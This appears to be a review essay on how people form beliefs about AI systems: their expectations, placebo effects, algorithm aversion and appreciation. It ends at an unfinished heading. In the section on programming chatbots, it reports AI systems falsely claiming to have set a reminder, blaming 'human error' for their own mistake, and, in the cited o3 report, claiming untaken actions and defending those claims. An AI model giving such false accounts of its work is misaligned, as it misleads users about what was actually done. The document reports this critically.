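Finally, people may have become used to AI's oddities by 2026. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found that participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, while those who followed the subject more closely did not. This result needs to be tested in another experiment before it can be relied on. The researchers propose varying how easily people can notice the pattern of errors, for example by scattering errors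 at random.

### Expecting a machine's skills to rise and fall together

Human projection depends on the idea that a machine has one general level of ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 203 online workers. Each participant answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of participants then saw the true scores.

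Participants who never saw the scores thought the AI had beaten them by 3 questions out of 12 on average, and that another person had beaten them by 0.8. Feedback reduced the overestimate but did not remove it. The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy on each topic to that of real people. Yet participants who had seen nearly all the results still thought the more accurate AI had answered about 0.6 more questions correctly per set than an equally accurate human.

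To study what people believed about each topic, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, the approach from educational testing that also inspired the projection model. It treats each score as the result of an ability and a difficulty and estimates both from the answers. Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected its abilities in different topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's. They would readily believe that a person knew a lot about video games and little about art, but were slower to believe it of an AI.

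That expectation was wrong in this experiment, though perhaps only because of how the researchers built the AI. They picked language models separately for each topic to match the human scores, so participants were judging a composite. The abilities of a single real system might be more or less closely correlated.

One result suggests that people don't treat a machine simply as another person. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set also lowered their estimate for the other person, but hardly lowered it for the AI. A statistical model in which people judged the AI independently of themselves fitted the data slightly better than one in which they started from their own results. For human partners, the second model fitted better. People could still be judging the AI by human standards if they ignore their own score but assume that it will struggle with whatever most humans find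 hard.

### From one answer to the next

Most people learn what a system can do by asking it a few questions and guessing how it would handle others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. They asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 standard test sets, on subjects including law, literature and mathematics.

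People do not always treat ability as a single general trait. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. The researchers therefore steered the survey toward pairs that were likely to change people's minds and collected 18,972 examples. A correct answer in college physics may lead someone to trust a model with elementary mathematics, but not with Japanese literature. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see mathematics as much more closely related to physics than to literature.

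This way of generalising can make a better model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has ten questions on each of the three subjects. After a short trial, the user trusts the first model only with arithmetic, and it gets all 10 questions right. Having seen the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, the user trusts it with all 30 questions, and it gets 20 right.

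The second model gives 10 more correct answers and also 10 wrong ones that the user did not expect. If a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, as when someone is collecting ideas for a party, the user is better off with the second model. When the harm is greater, as it may be with a medical question, the first model is the better choice, even though it can do nothing that the second cannot. An ordinary benchmark would not reveal this problem, because it gives both models the same questions, whereas people choose their questions according to what they think a model can do.

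Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would give them. The researchers inferred this from a statistical model of survey answers and did not watch people use the systems. The language models they tested are also outdated, and newer ones may have fewer surprising gaps. But a system's usefulness should still depend on whether people can tell where it will fail.

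Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion using only a mathematical model. In the model, a worker who overrates an AI system puts too little effort into each project, and over a certain range, a more powerful system reduces what the two achieve together. The model shows that this could happen, but it doesn't measure how often it does.

### Predicting what a machine would choose

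Many decisions have no correct answer, such as how much to give to charity or how large a risk to take with savings. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) examines what people expect an AI system to choose in such cases. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions about gambling, waiting for money, sharing it and playing simple games, all for small real payments. They then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. The study compared these predictions with GPT-4o's choices.

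| Decision | Average human choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's. For the bet in the table, people expected GPT-4o to gamble more than they did, but it gambled far less. Few would have guessed that GPT-4o would give away almost half its tokens but hardly ever cooperate in the game.

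Participants also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. A participant who gave a stranger 10 more tokens than another participant expected GPT-4o to give about 3.5 more. Because participants could have been repeating numbers they remembered, He and colleagues also asked them to predict the chatbot's choice in a sharing decision they had not faced themselves. More generous participants again expected the chatbot to be more generous.

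In September 2025, another 300 people predicted the choices of other participants instead. They projected their own preferences about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate. People's choices are, on average, fairly similar, so their own preferences are a reasonable starting point for predicting what other people will choose, but a poor one for predicting a system whose choices differ from most people's.

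This result doesn't necessarily contradict Kelly and colleagues' finding that people's view of their own performance mattered less when they judged an AI than when they judged a person. Their experiment was about knowledge, while this one was about preferences, and people may think that a machine knows far more than they do but still assume that it would want what they want.

Participants who used AI on at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than those who used it less often, and they projected their own preferences onto it about as much. He and colleagues expect this self-projection to continue with newer models. A newer model might choose more like the average person, but if it gives everyone the same answer, people with different preferences cannot all be right to expect it to choose as they would.

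The consequences depend on how unusual a person's preferences are. In the mathematical model that accompanies the experiment, people with typical preferences lose little by letting an AI decide for them. People with very unusual preferences can see that the AI will not choose as they would, so they decide for themselves. Those in between lose the most, because they expect the AI to choose roughly as they would and hand over decisions they should have made themselves.

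## What happens when people think a system can do more than it can

People can overrate even a system that does nothing. Researchers sometimes build one so that any benefit users report must come from the users' beliefs, from chance or from how the researchers ran the experiment.

### A mood meter that moved at random

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A dial on the same page, the "E-meter", supposedly showed how positive or negative an algorithm rated the writing. It actually moved at random with each word of more than four letters, with a slight bias that made it drift slowly toward one end. Its median accuracy rating was 5 out of 7 ("slightly accurate"), and nearly twice as many people rated it accurate as inaccurate.

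Some participants tested the dial, but not thoroughly. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the dial go up both times, and decided that the algorithm treated family and trust as positive. A random dial would go up both times in about one of four such tests, so anyone who writes three paragraphs will see many such coincidences. Others explained away the misses. One person, whose dial did not quite match the writing, commented, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another called the dial somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events had been negative, but then called it "rather accurate".

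The output was also vague enough to fit almost anything. Three emotional events will often include something good and something bad, so a dial that points either way is partly right. Three participants wrote as if the dial could detect how they really felt, whatever their words said. Someone who believes this can treat even a mismatch as evidence that the dial works, since it may have detected a mood that the writing hid.

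The study was a small pilot with no working meter for comparison. Four of the 12 participants were contacts of the researchers, who revised the design after each participant. A dial that drifts up or down will match the overall mood of about half its users by chance, so those people had some reason to think it worked. The study is therefore better evidence of how people excuse a system's mistakes than of how many people a random system would fool.

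### Feed settings that did not work

For *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) ran an interview study and an online study of settings for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. One slider was supposed to control how popular the posts would be, but it just shuffled them. When the feed was not what users expected, they often blamed themselves.

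A larger test found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) gave 762 adults from a random sample of US households a Twitter feed with a working slider, a sham slider or none. The sham slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

Hsu and colleagues also tested four explanations for the effect. People might expect the slider to improve the feed and then see what they expect. They might enjoy clicking something and seeing a change, or like having a control available even if they never touch it. Or the shuffled feed might really be more interesting. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, as the first explanation predicted, and the predictions of the other three failed. But people chose whether to use the slider, so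 those who did may have been easier to please.

Choice alone probably does not create an illusion of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted. A slider labelled "popularity" gives people a reason to expect a result beyond having a choice.

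### Believing that an AI is helping

A placebo is a sham treatment, such as a sugar pill, that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar effect with AI. They told people that an AI system was studying them through their webcams and choosing word puzzles to suit their stress levels, but nothing adjusted the puzzles.

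Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, used a quicker task. A letter appeared for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters it was. A sham AI supposedly set the pace according to their stress, as measured by electrodes on their fingers. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The researchers described it as a plain mouse in one round, a mouse with predictive AI in another, and a mouse with AI and a body sensor in a third.

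The table compares each person's results with and without the supposed help. For Kosch and colleagues, it shows the second of two experiments.

| Experiment | What people thought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, 75 people | They would solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with AI and 21.1 without | They solved 61.2% with AI and 60.8% without |
| Kloft and colleagues, 64 people | They would get, or had got, 142 of 200 letters right with AI and 130 without | They got 90.1% right with AI and 89.4% without, and were 7 milliseconds faster with it |
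| von Felten and colleagues, 28 people | Expected performance was 5.6 out of 7 with either kind of AI and 3.6 without | They missed 8.2% or 9.0% of targets with AI and 9.0% without, at about the same speed |

In the word puzzles, the gap in expectations was about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. After they finished, people still thought they had done better with the AI. Kosch and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits what one already believes, explains this. When an easy puzzle follows a mistake, people may take it as a sign that the AI is helping, and they can easily forget the hard puzzles that followed other mistakes.

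Their first experiment, with 255 people split into three groups, gave a more mixed result. People expected more of themselves when they thought an AI was reacting to their errors, but the webcam story had no clear effect. Neither story changed how many puzzles people solved. In both experiments, people with higher expectations tended to perform better, but this correlation is weak evidence that expectations improve performance, because raising average expectations did not change average performance.

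Kloft and colleagues found only a tiny improvement in performance. Participants responded seven milliseconds faster, which is about 1% of the response time, or 0.12 standard deviations. Practice between the first and second halves of the task made them 23 milliseconds faster. The headline of Aalto University's article about the study, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, could easily suggest a bigger effect. It is also doubtful that belief caused the improvement. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and 10 said they had not believed in it at all, yet the gain in speed did not depend on their answers. Some may have claimed doubts in hindsight, since the researchers had revealed the deception before asking.

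Half of the participants had read that the AI was unreliable, made people perform worse and raised their stress, but they still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, 90 people read this negative description and made predictions without doing the task. Those who first had to answer questions about the description correctly no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, though they still expected to be faster. Some of the original optimism may therefore have come from people who read the description carelessly.

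The mouse experiment was too small to detect an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues found, but its interviews are more informative. Participants described the mouse that supposedly had predictive AI as "smoother" and "faster", one was pleased not to have to make such large hand movements, and nobody suspected a trick. Yet their questionnaire ratings of workload and usability did not improve, so the praise may have been partly an attempt to answer the interviewer's questions. Von Felten and colleagues call marketing that exaggerates how much AI a product contains "AI washing". Some companies already sell "AI-assisted" mice that just have a button that opens a chatbot.

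Inflated expectations could affect people's decisions even if performance stays the same. Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking* describes research in which people who expected a lot from sham technology made riskier decisions. Inflated expectations also make it harder to evaluate real AI tools. If volunteers know which tool is the new AI, their enthusiasm can raise its ratings, so Kosch and colleagues recommend comparing it with a sham version.

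### The belief that phones listen

Many people who see an oddly well-timed advertisement, as Jessa did for air mattresses, conclude that their phone recorded a conversation and sent it to advertisers. Phones can record speech, and companies do track people to choose advertisements for them, but the question is whether they use recorded conversations to do so.

*Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) examined 17,260 Android apps and used a program to operate some of them while recording the data they sent. It found no app that secretly switched on the microphone and sent out the sound, but some apps recorded the screen and sent the images to other companies without telling the user. People who suspected secret recording were therefore right about some apps, but wrong about what those apps recorded. The test could have missed some listening because a program, not a person, operated the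 phones, and because an app might turn speech into text on the phone and send only the text.

In 2019 the security company Wandera played pet food commercials to two phones for half an hour on each of three days, and kept two identical phones in a silent room. No pet food advertisements followed, and the phones exposed to the commercials did not use noticeably more data or battery power. Constant recording would be hard to hide from this test, because 12 hours of audio a day would come to about 130 megabytes even at the low sound quality of 24 kilobits per second. But the text of 12 hours of continuous talk would be less than one megabyte, so data use is poor evidence against an app that transcribes speech on the phone.

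Advertisers can usually target people without listening through the microphone. They can use people's searches, purchases and locations, and they can guess who lives together from a shared internet connection. Suppose a woman mentions kayaks at dinner, and her husband looks them up that evening. Both may see kayak advertisements the next day, but if she does not know about his search, the conversation is the only cause she can see. She may also have mentioned kayaks in the first place because she had scrolled past an advertisement for them without noticing it.

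Coincidence will produce some matches too. Suppose someone talks about ten products and sees 100 advertisements a day, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being for any particular one of those products. That person will see a match about once every five days by luck alone. The match is easier to remember than the other 499 advertisements and makes a good story, and a friend who hears it may start watching for matches as well.

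Companies have also given people grounds for suspicion. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over recordings that its voice assistant, Siri, made after switching on by mistake. Some plaintiffs said they had then seen advertisements for things they had been discussing. Apple denied wrongdoing. The case confirms that devices sometimes record people who have not asked them to. In 2023 and 2024, the news outlet 404 Media reported that Cox Media Group had been offering advertisers a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used conversations near phones and other devices. Cox said that it did not listen to conversations. It was willing to sell the idea of advertising based on them, but its sales pitch may have exaggerated what the service did.

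### What programmers expected of a chatbot

Researchers can compare what people ask a chatbot to do with what it is able to do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) used records from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and could only exchange text within a single conversation. The researchers used language models to search 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python for those in which the user probably assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. They checked 754 by hand, and in 450 of them the user seemed to have made that assumption.

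| What the user seemed to assume | Example of a request | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| It can open web pages | Read the instructions at this link | 221 |
| It works like a calculator | Work out this integral | 85 |
| It can run programs | Test whether this code works | 84 |
| It can make pictures, sound or video | Draw a horse with three heads | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | Repeat something I told you before | 8 |
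| It can act on the user's computer | Copy the code to my clipboard | 7 |
| Its knowledge is up to date | Rewrite this for the latest version | 6 |
| It obeys a command to clear its memory | "clear" | 5 |

A request is only indirect evidence of what a user believes. Some users may have been testing the chatbot, and others seem to have pasted in a whole homework assignment without considering which parts the chatbot could do. The screening missed an unknown number of cases, so the counts are minimums. They also leave out misconceptions that don't lead to a recognisable request, such as not realising that the same question can get different answers.

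Users often got no clear sign that they had asked for something impossible. The chatbot explicitly said it could not do what was asked in only 31% of the 450 conversations. The rate was 63% when users wanted a picture or other non-text output, but only 25% when they expected it to open a web page. A text-only program can write a plausible summary of a page it has never opened more easily than it can fake a picture. In one conversation, the chatbot said it had set a reminder for a phone call two days later, though it had no way to deliver one. In another, it wrote a program for a weather dataset it could not see and guessed the column names. When the program failed, the chatbot told the user to check the data.

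Such replies may help a mistaken belief persist. O'Brien and colleagues roughly identified users by their internet addresses. Of the 144 users who had expected the chatbot to open a web page, 18% expected it again in another conversation. None of the 62 who had wanted a picture or other non-text output repeated that expectation. An obvious failure may have taught these users what the chatbot could not do, but some may have gone elsewhere instead.

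### Right for one product, wrong for another

Most of these requests would be reasonable today, because many chatbots can search the web, run code and make pictures. Even at the time, whether a request was reasonable depended on the product. OpenAI introduced a tool for running Python with GPT-4 in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later as a standard feature. Expecting GPT-4 to run code could therefore be right for a subscriber but was wrong for someone using the free site.

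*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains mistaken beliefs about what these systems can do by separating the model from the product built around it. For example, ordinary conversations do not change the numbers a model learned in training. The model can also use the text of the current conversation, up to a limit, and a company may add separate storage that carries information from one conversation to the next. "It remembers everything about me" and "it remembers nothing about me" can therefore both be wrong, and what the system remembers may change when the company changes a setting.

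Experts and institutions make similar mistakes. The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes journals, warns in its AI policy that some models present an incomplete picture because their training material ends at a certain date. This is true of a model working alone, but Lin points out that the product an author uses may also search for newer information.

### Why asking the chatbot can mislead

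When users ask a chatbot what it can do, the answer can be fluent but false, because a language model produces a description of itself in much the same way as any other text. Whether it can search the web, for example, depends on how a company has set up the product, which may have happened after the model's training ended. Unless the company gives the model an accurate list of its tools, its answer may be a guess, and could overstate or understate its abilities. So it can be reasonable for a user to doubt a chatbot that says "I can't."

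A chatbot can also give a false answer when users ask about a mistake. One user in the study by O'Brien and colleagues noticed that the chatbot's total for a neural network differed from the result of the program it had supplied. The chatbot replied that "Manual calculations are prone to human error", although no human had calculated anything. O'Brien and colleagues also quote a technical report on o3, a later OpenAI model, which found that it often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken and defended these claims when users challenged them. So a more capable model can still give a false account of what it did. Users can get better evidence from a record that the software keeps automatically, such as a list of the pages it opened. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the interface display what a chatbot can do and, above all, which commonly expected abilities it lacks.

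Companies may have little commercial incentive to tell users what their systems cannot do. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages from the chat histories of 36 undergraduates. An apology from ChatGPT predicted greater use the following week better than any kind of completed task did. When ChatGPT said in advance that it could not do something, students' use suffered at least as much as after an error. These are correlations in a small group, and keen students may have received more apologies because they worked on a problem for longer. But a company that followed this pattern to maximise use would have its chatbot attempt a task and apologise later, which would leave users with a poorer idea of what it can do.

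### Citations and long explanations

People also judge a chatbot's reliability by features of its answers. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, 20 people at a British university used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, inside the Edge browser. Most thought of it as a search engine that summarised what it found. This belief was close to the truth, because Copilot based its answers on web searches, but it encouraged them to trust the links Copilot provided. Many felt that having a citation was enough and did not open it.

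One participant who did open a link had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The participant took the source to be part of Britain's National Health Service and assumed it was reliable, but the page was about Sage & Thyme, a training course on talking to people in distress. The participant still thought the answer was probably correct because it sounded logical. Others said they would check important answers with a search engine, which could lead them back to the sources Copilot had used. When an answer was poor, participants often blamed their own wording, as users of the sham slider had blamed themselves. None of the 20 asked Copilot how it produced its answers.

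Length can have a similar effect to citations. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

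This may be another case of projection. A person who can explain an answer at length usually knows something about the subject, but a language model can explain a wrong answer at length as easily as a right one. Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to express more doubt when the model assigned its answer a lower probability. People's confidence came closer to the models' accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

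### Strange answers, magic and AI literacy

Ammari and colleagues describe research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) on how people react to nonsensical answers from ChatGPT. People who had studied computer science or used language models a lot treated a bizarre answer as an error and carried on. Novices were more likely to take the failure as a sign that the model had acted of its own accord, which they found uncanny and which made them more afraid of AI in general. Experienced users know that language models can produce nonsense, but novices may not know of anything other than a person that can produce sentences.

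*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used data from several countries and six further studies, and found that people who understood AI less well were usually more willing to use it. People surveyed for the paper had expected the opposite, but fear does not necessarily make people with little knowledge avoid AI. Beliefs about how capable or ethical AI was did not explain the difference in willingness. People with lower literacy more often saw AI as magical and felt awe when it did things that seemed to require human qualities. The link between literacy and willingness was weaker for tasks that did not seem to require those qualities.

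This finding complicates the idea that people use AI too readily because they overrate its ability. A person can be amazed that a program writes poems without thinking the poems are good. Correcting their estimate of the program's accuracy might therefore have little effect on their willingness to use it. Tully and colleagues suggest that explaining how AI works could reduce its appeal by making it seem less magical.

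## What happens when people underrate a system or hold it to a different standard

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as grades and parole violations better than human experts, but the experts were sceptical. A later review of 136 studies on health and behaviour found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Several beliefs about machines could lead people to turn down a better forecast, and experimenters have tried to find out which ones matter.

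### Losing confidence after an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react when they see an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how past business students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

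The model forecast better than the participants, though neither forecast well. Its forecasts missed by 22 percentile points on average and theirs by 27. Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. In the admissions task, 74% of people who had seen the model perform chose a human forecaster, according to the law article *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, by Ethan Lowens. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing a human's larger errors did not significantly reduce the number who chose the human.

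In another experiment, people ranked the 50 US states by how many airline passengers departed from them. They also estimated how many states they and the model would each rank exactly right.

| States ranked exactly right, out of 50 | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen no forecasts | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Expected by people who had seen both | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual | 6.0 | 2.2 |

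People began with far too high an opinion of the model, so it was reasonable to lose some confidence in it, but switching to a worse forecaster was a mistake. Even after seeing both sets of forecasts, they estimated that they had made about four times as many perfect forecasts as they really had, while their estimate for the model was less than three times the true number. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before they would bet on it.

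The effect was not always large. In the airline experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this experiment, the largest of the five, partly because some similar studies had given weaker results.

People might also choose a human because they hope for a perfect answer. Suppose a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 20 points the other half, while an algorithm is always off by 8. The algorithm's average error is smaller (8 points versus 10). But if being off by 8 feels 70% as bad as being off by 20, the human disappoints less on average, because half of the human's forecasts are exactly right. Chicago Booth describes research that supports this explanation. However, the explanation does not fit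 the 2015 experiments, where participants thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right, even in groups that mostly bet on the human.

### Whether an algorithm can learn

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster on particular skills. Participants credited the model with consistency and with avoiding obvious mistakes, but thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. The participants' own forecasts gave little evidence of this. In the second experiment, 206 people made 15 forecasts, saw the right answer after each, and then made ten more. Their average error was 29.1 points on the first 15 and 28.6 on the last ten.

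In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) conclude from seven experiments that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Walsh, in *Building Trust with the Algorithms in Our Lives*, describes one experiment in which participants chose between a psychologist and an algorithm to assess someone's personality. With no further information, 75% chose the psychologist. Other participants saw that the accuracy of both had risen from 60% in the first three months to 80% over the first year, and 66% of them chose the algorithm.

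The records showed that the algorithm could improve, but also that it was as accurate as the psychologist, which many people may have doubted. This comparison alone cannot separate the effects of these two facts. Adding a group that saw both advisers stay at 70% would help. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five experiments, with 1,167 people, that used a simpler method. Participants relied more on an algorithm in financial and healthcare tasks when it was labeled "learning".

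The belief that an algorithm won't learn from its errors is wrong about some systems but not all. Dietvorst and colleagues had built their model beforehand from past data, so participants who doubted that it would learn were right.

The ability to learn can also count against an algorithm. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that consumers were less forgiving of a brand's algorithm error if the algorithm used machine learning or seemed human. Perhaps people choosing an adviser believe a system that can learn will improve, while people looking back on harm think such a system should have known better.

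### What a formula leaves out

People also expect algorithms to overlook what is unique about them. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Longoni and colleagues (2019) that found this belief, along with greater trust in human advisers such as doctors. Ratings collected by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the belief applies mainly to judgments about people. Participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but not at treating each US state individually.

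The belief is partly correct. A formula that uses eight facts about an applicant makes the same forecast for any two applicants who share those facts, however much they differ in other ways. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on numbers and exclude qualitative information, which changes the nature of the decision.

But a person who notices individual details may not use them well. In the admissions experiment, participants had the same information about each student as the model and could treat every student as a special case, yet their forecasts were worse than the model's. A doctor has an advantage over those participants, because a doctor can ask the patient a question that is not on any form.

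### The same loan decisions under two labels

*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) reports an experiment in which 179 Americans judged predictions about whether ten loan applicants would repay. Half the participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the rest read that a statistical model had. After each prediction, they learned whether the applicant had repaid. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, and all four marked a good customer as a bad risk. In a biased version of the experiment, all four of these customers were women, while in an unbiased version, two were women and two were men.

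Participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and less understandable than the analyst, and were less willing to have their own bank use it. The gaps ranged from about a quarter to half a standard deviation. The biased analyst and the unbiased model got similar ratings. In written comments, two participants praised the biased analyst as fair.

Before the first error, people rated the analyst and the model about equally, so they were not simply hostile to algorithms. The ratings diverged after an error, mainly in the biased version. The concentration in the biased version is less certain, because the groups had only about 45 people each and one rejected woman is not enough to show that an assessor is biased. By chance, 57% of the people who saw the model were women, compared with 35% of those who saw the analyst, but Mok and colleagues found no significant difference between men's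 and women's answers.

Since the evidence was the same, the different ratings must come from what participants already believed about analysts and models or wanted from them. Their view that the model was less understandable is the hardest to defend, because no participant learned how either assessor had reached a prediction. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner argued in 2022 that human decision-makers are often black boxes too, but that people project their own way of deciding onto other humans and mistake this for understanding. The ratings fit that argument but do not test it, because no participant had to explain how the analyst decided.

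A harsher view of the model's fairness is easier to justify, because a bank can question or dismiss a single analyst who turns women away, but a model could apply the same bias to every customer at every branch. People can therefore agree about what happened and still reasonably draw different conclusions. But it is still wrong to call an analyst fair if they rejected every woman who would have repaid.

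Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, suggest that some of what looks like a dislike of algorithms may be a dislike of unconventional ways of deciding, since the human is also the conventional choice in many comparisons.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference, which they call by the name in the title. People who show it give more weight to advice when told it comes from an algorithm. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, were advised that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the true weight was 164 pounds. Some participants read that the advice was the average of other people's estimates, and others that an algorithm had calculated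 it from such estimates.

Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means a person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move up 9 pounds for the algorithm and 6 for the people. Both groups probably moved too little, because the usual recommendation is to go halfway toward the guess of one random person, and this advice combined hundreds of guesses.

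People also preferred algorithmic advice when predicting how songs would rank in the charts and how attractive one person would find another. Logg and colleagues asked 199 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected aversion to the algorithm's advice.

Logg and colleagues' findings conflict less with those of Dietvorst and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues accept that people rely more on human judgment after seeing an algorithm err, as Dzindolet and colleagues also found in 2002. But they point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen any forecasts chose the model more often than the human. In the weight-guessing task, people gave their second answer without learning whether the advice was right, so they had not seen the algorithm make a mistake.

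People's reactions to an algorithm also depend on the alternative. People tend to give other people's advice too little weight, so someone who prefers their own forecast to an algorithm's may be overconfident rather than averse to algorithms. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation of algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Participants in the 2015 experiments seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

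Logg and colleagues use the term "theory of machine" for people's beliefs about how algorithmic judgment differs from human judgment. The term is modelled on "theory of mind", which psychologists use for understanding what other people think and want. Someone who believes that machines calculate well but miss what is special about a person will welcome an algorithm's estimate of a weight but reject its medical advice. That belief is enough to explain both reactions, without any general liking or dislike of algorithms.

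### Task, stakes and expertise

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They could also change how subjective a task seemed. In a test described by Boston University, more people clicked on a Facebook advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it said that studies showed "objective, quantifiable data" to be the best way to choose a date. The appeal to studies alone may have attracted some of those clicks. Predicting attraction is highly subjective, yet Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation there, possibly because their participants compared an algorithm with a group of strangers who had no special insight into the couple.

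Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes survey experiments in which participants generally preferred whichever decision-maker was cheaper, faster and more accurate, but chose a human more often as the stakes rose. That can be sensible if a human is more likely to notice that a case is unusual, but it can also do harm if the human is less accurate, because errors do the most damage when the stakes are high.

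Experts can be more resistant to algorithms than laypeople. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Fine, Le and Miller analysed 381 judges' answers about whether AI could remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions. Judges worried that AI would make bias worse and that computers would replace them. An expert may know of real weaknesses in an algorithm, but also has more reason than a layperson to trust their own judgment and to fear for their job.

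### What the meta-analyses found

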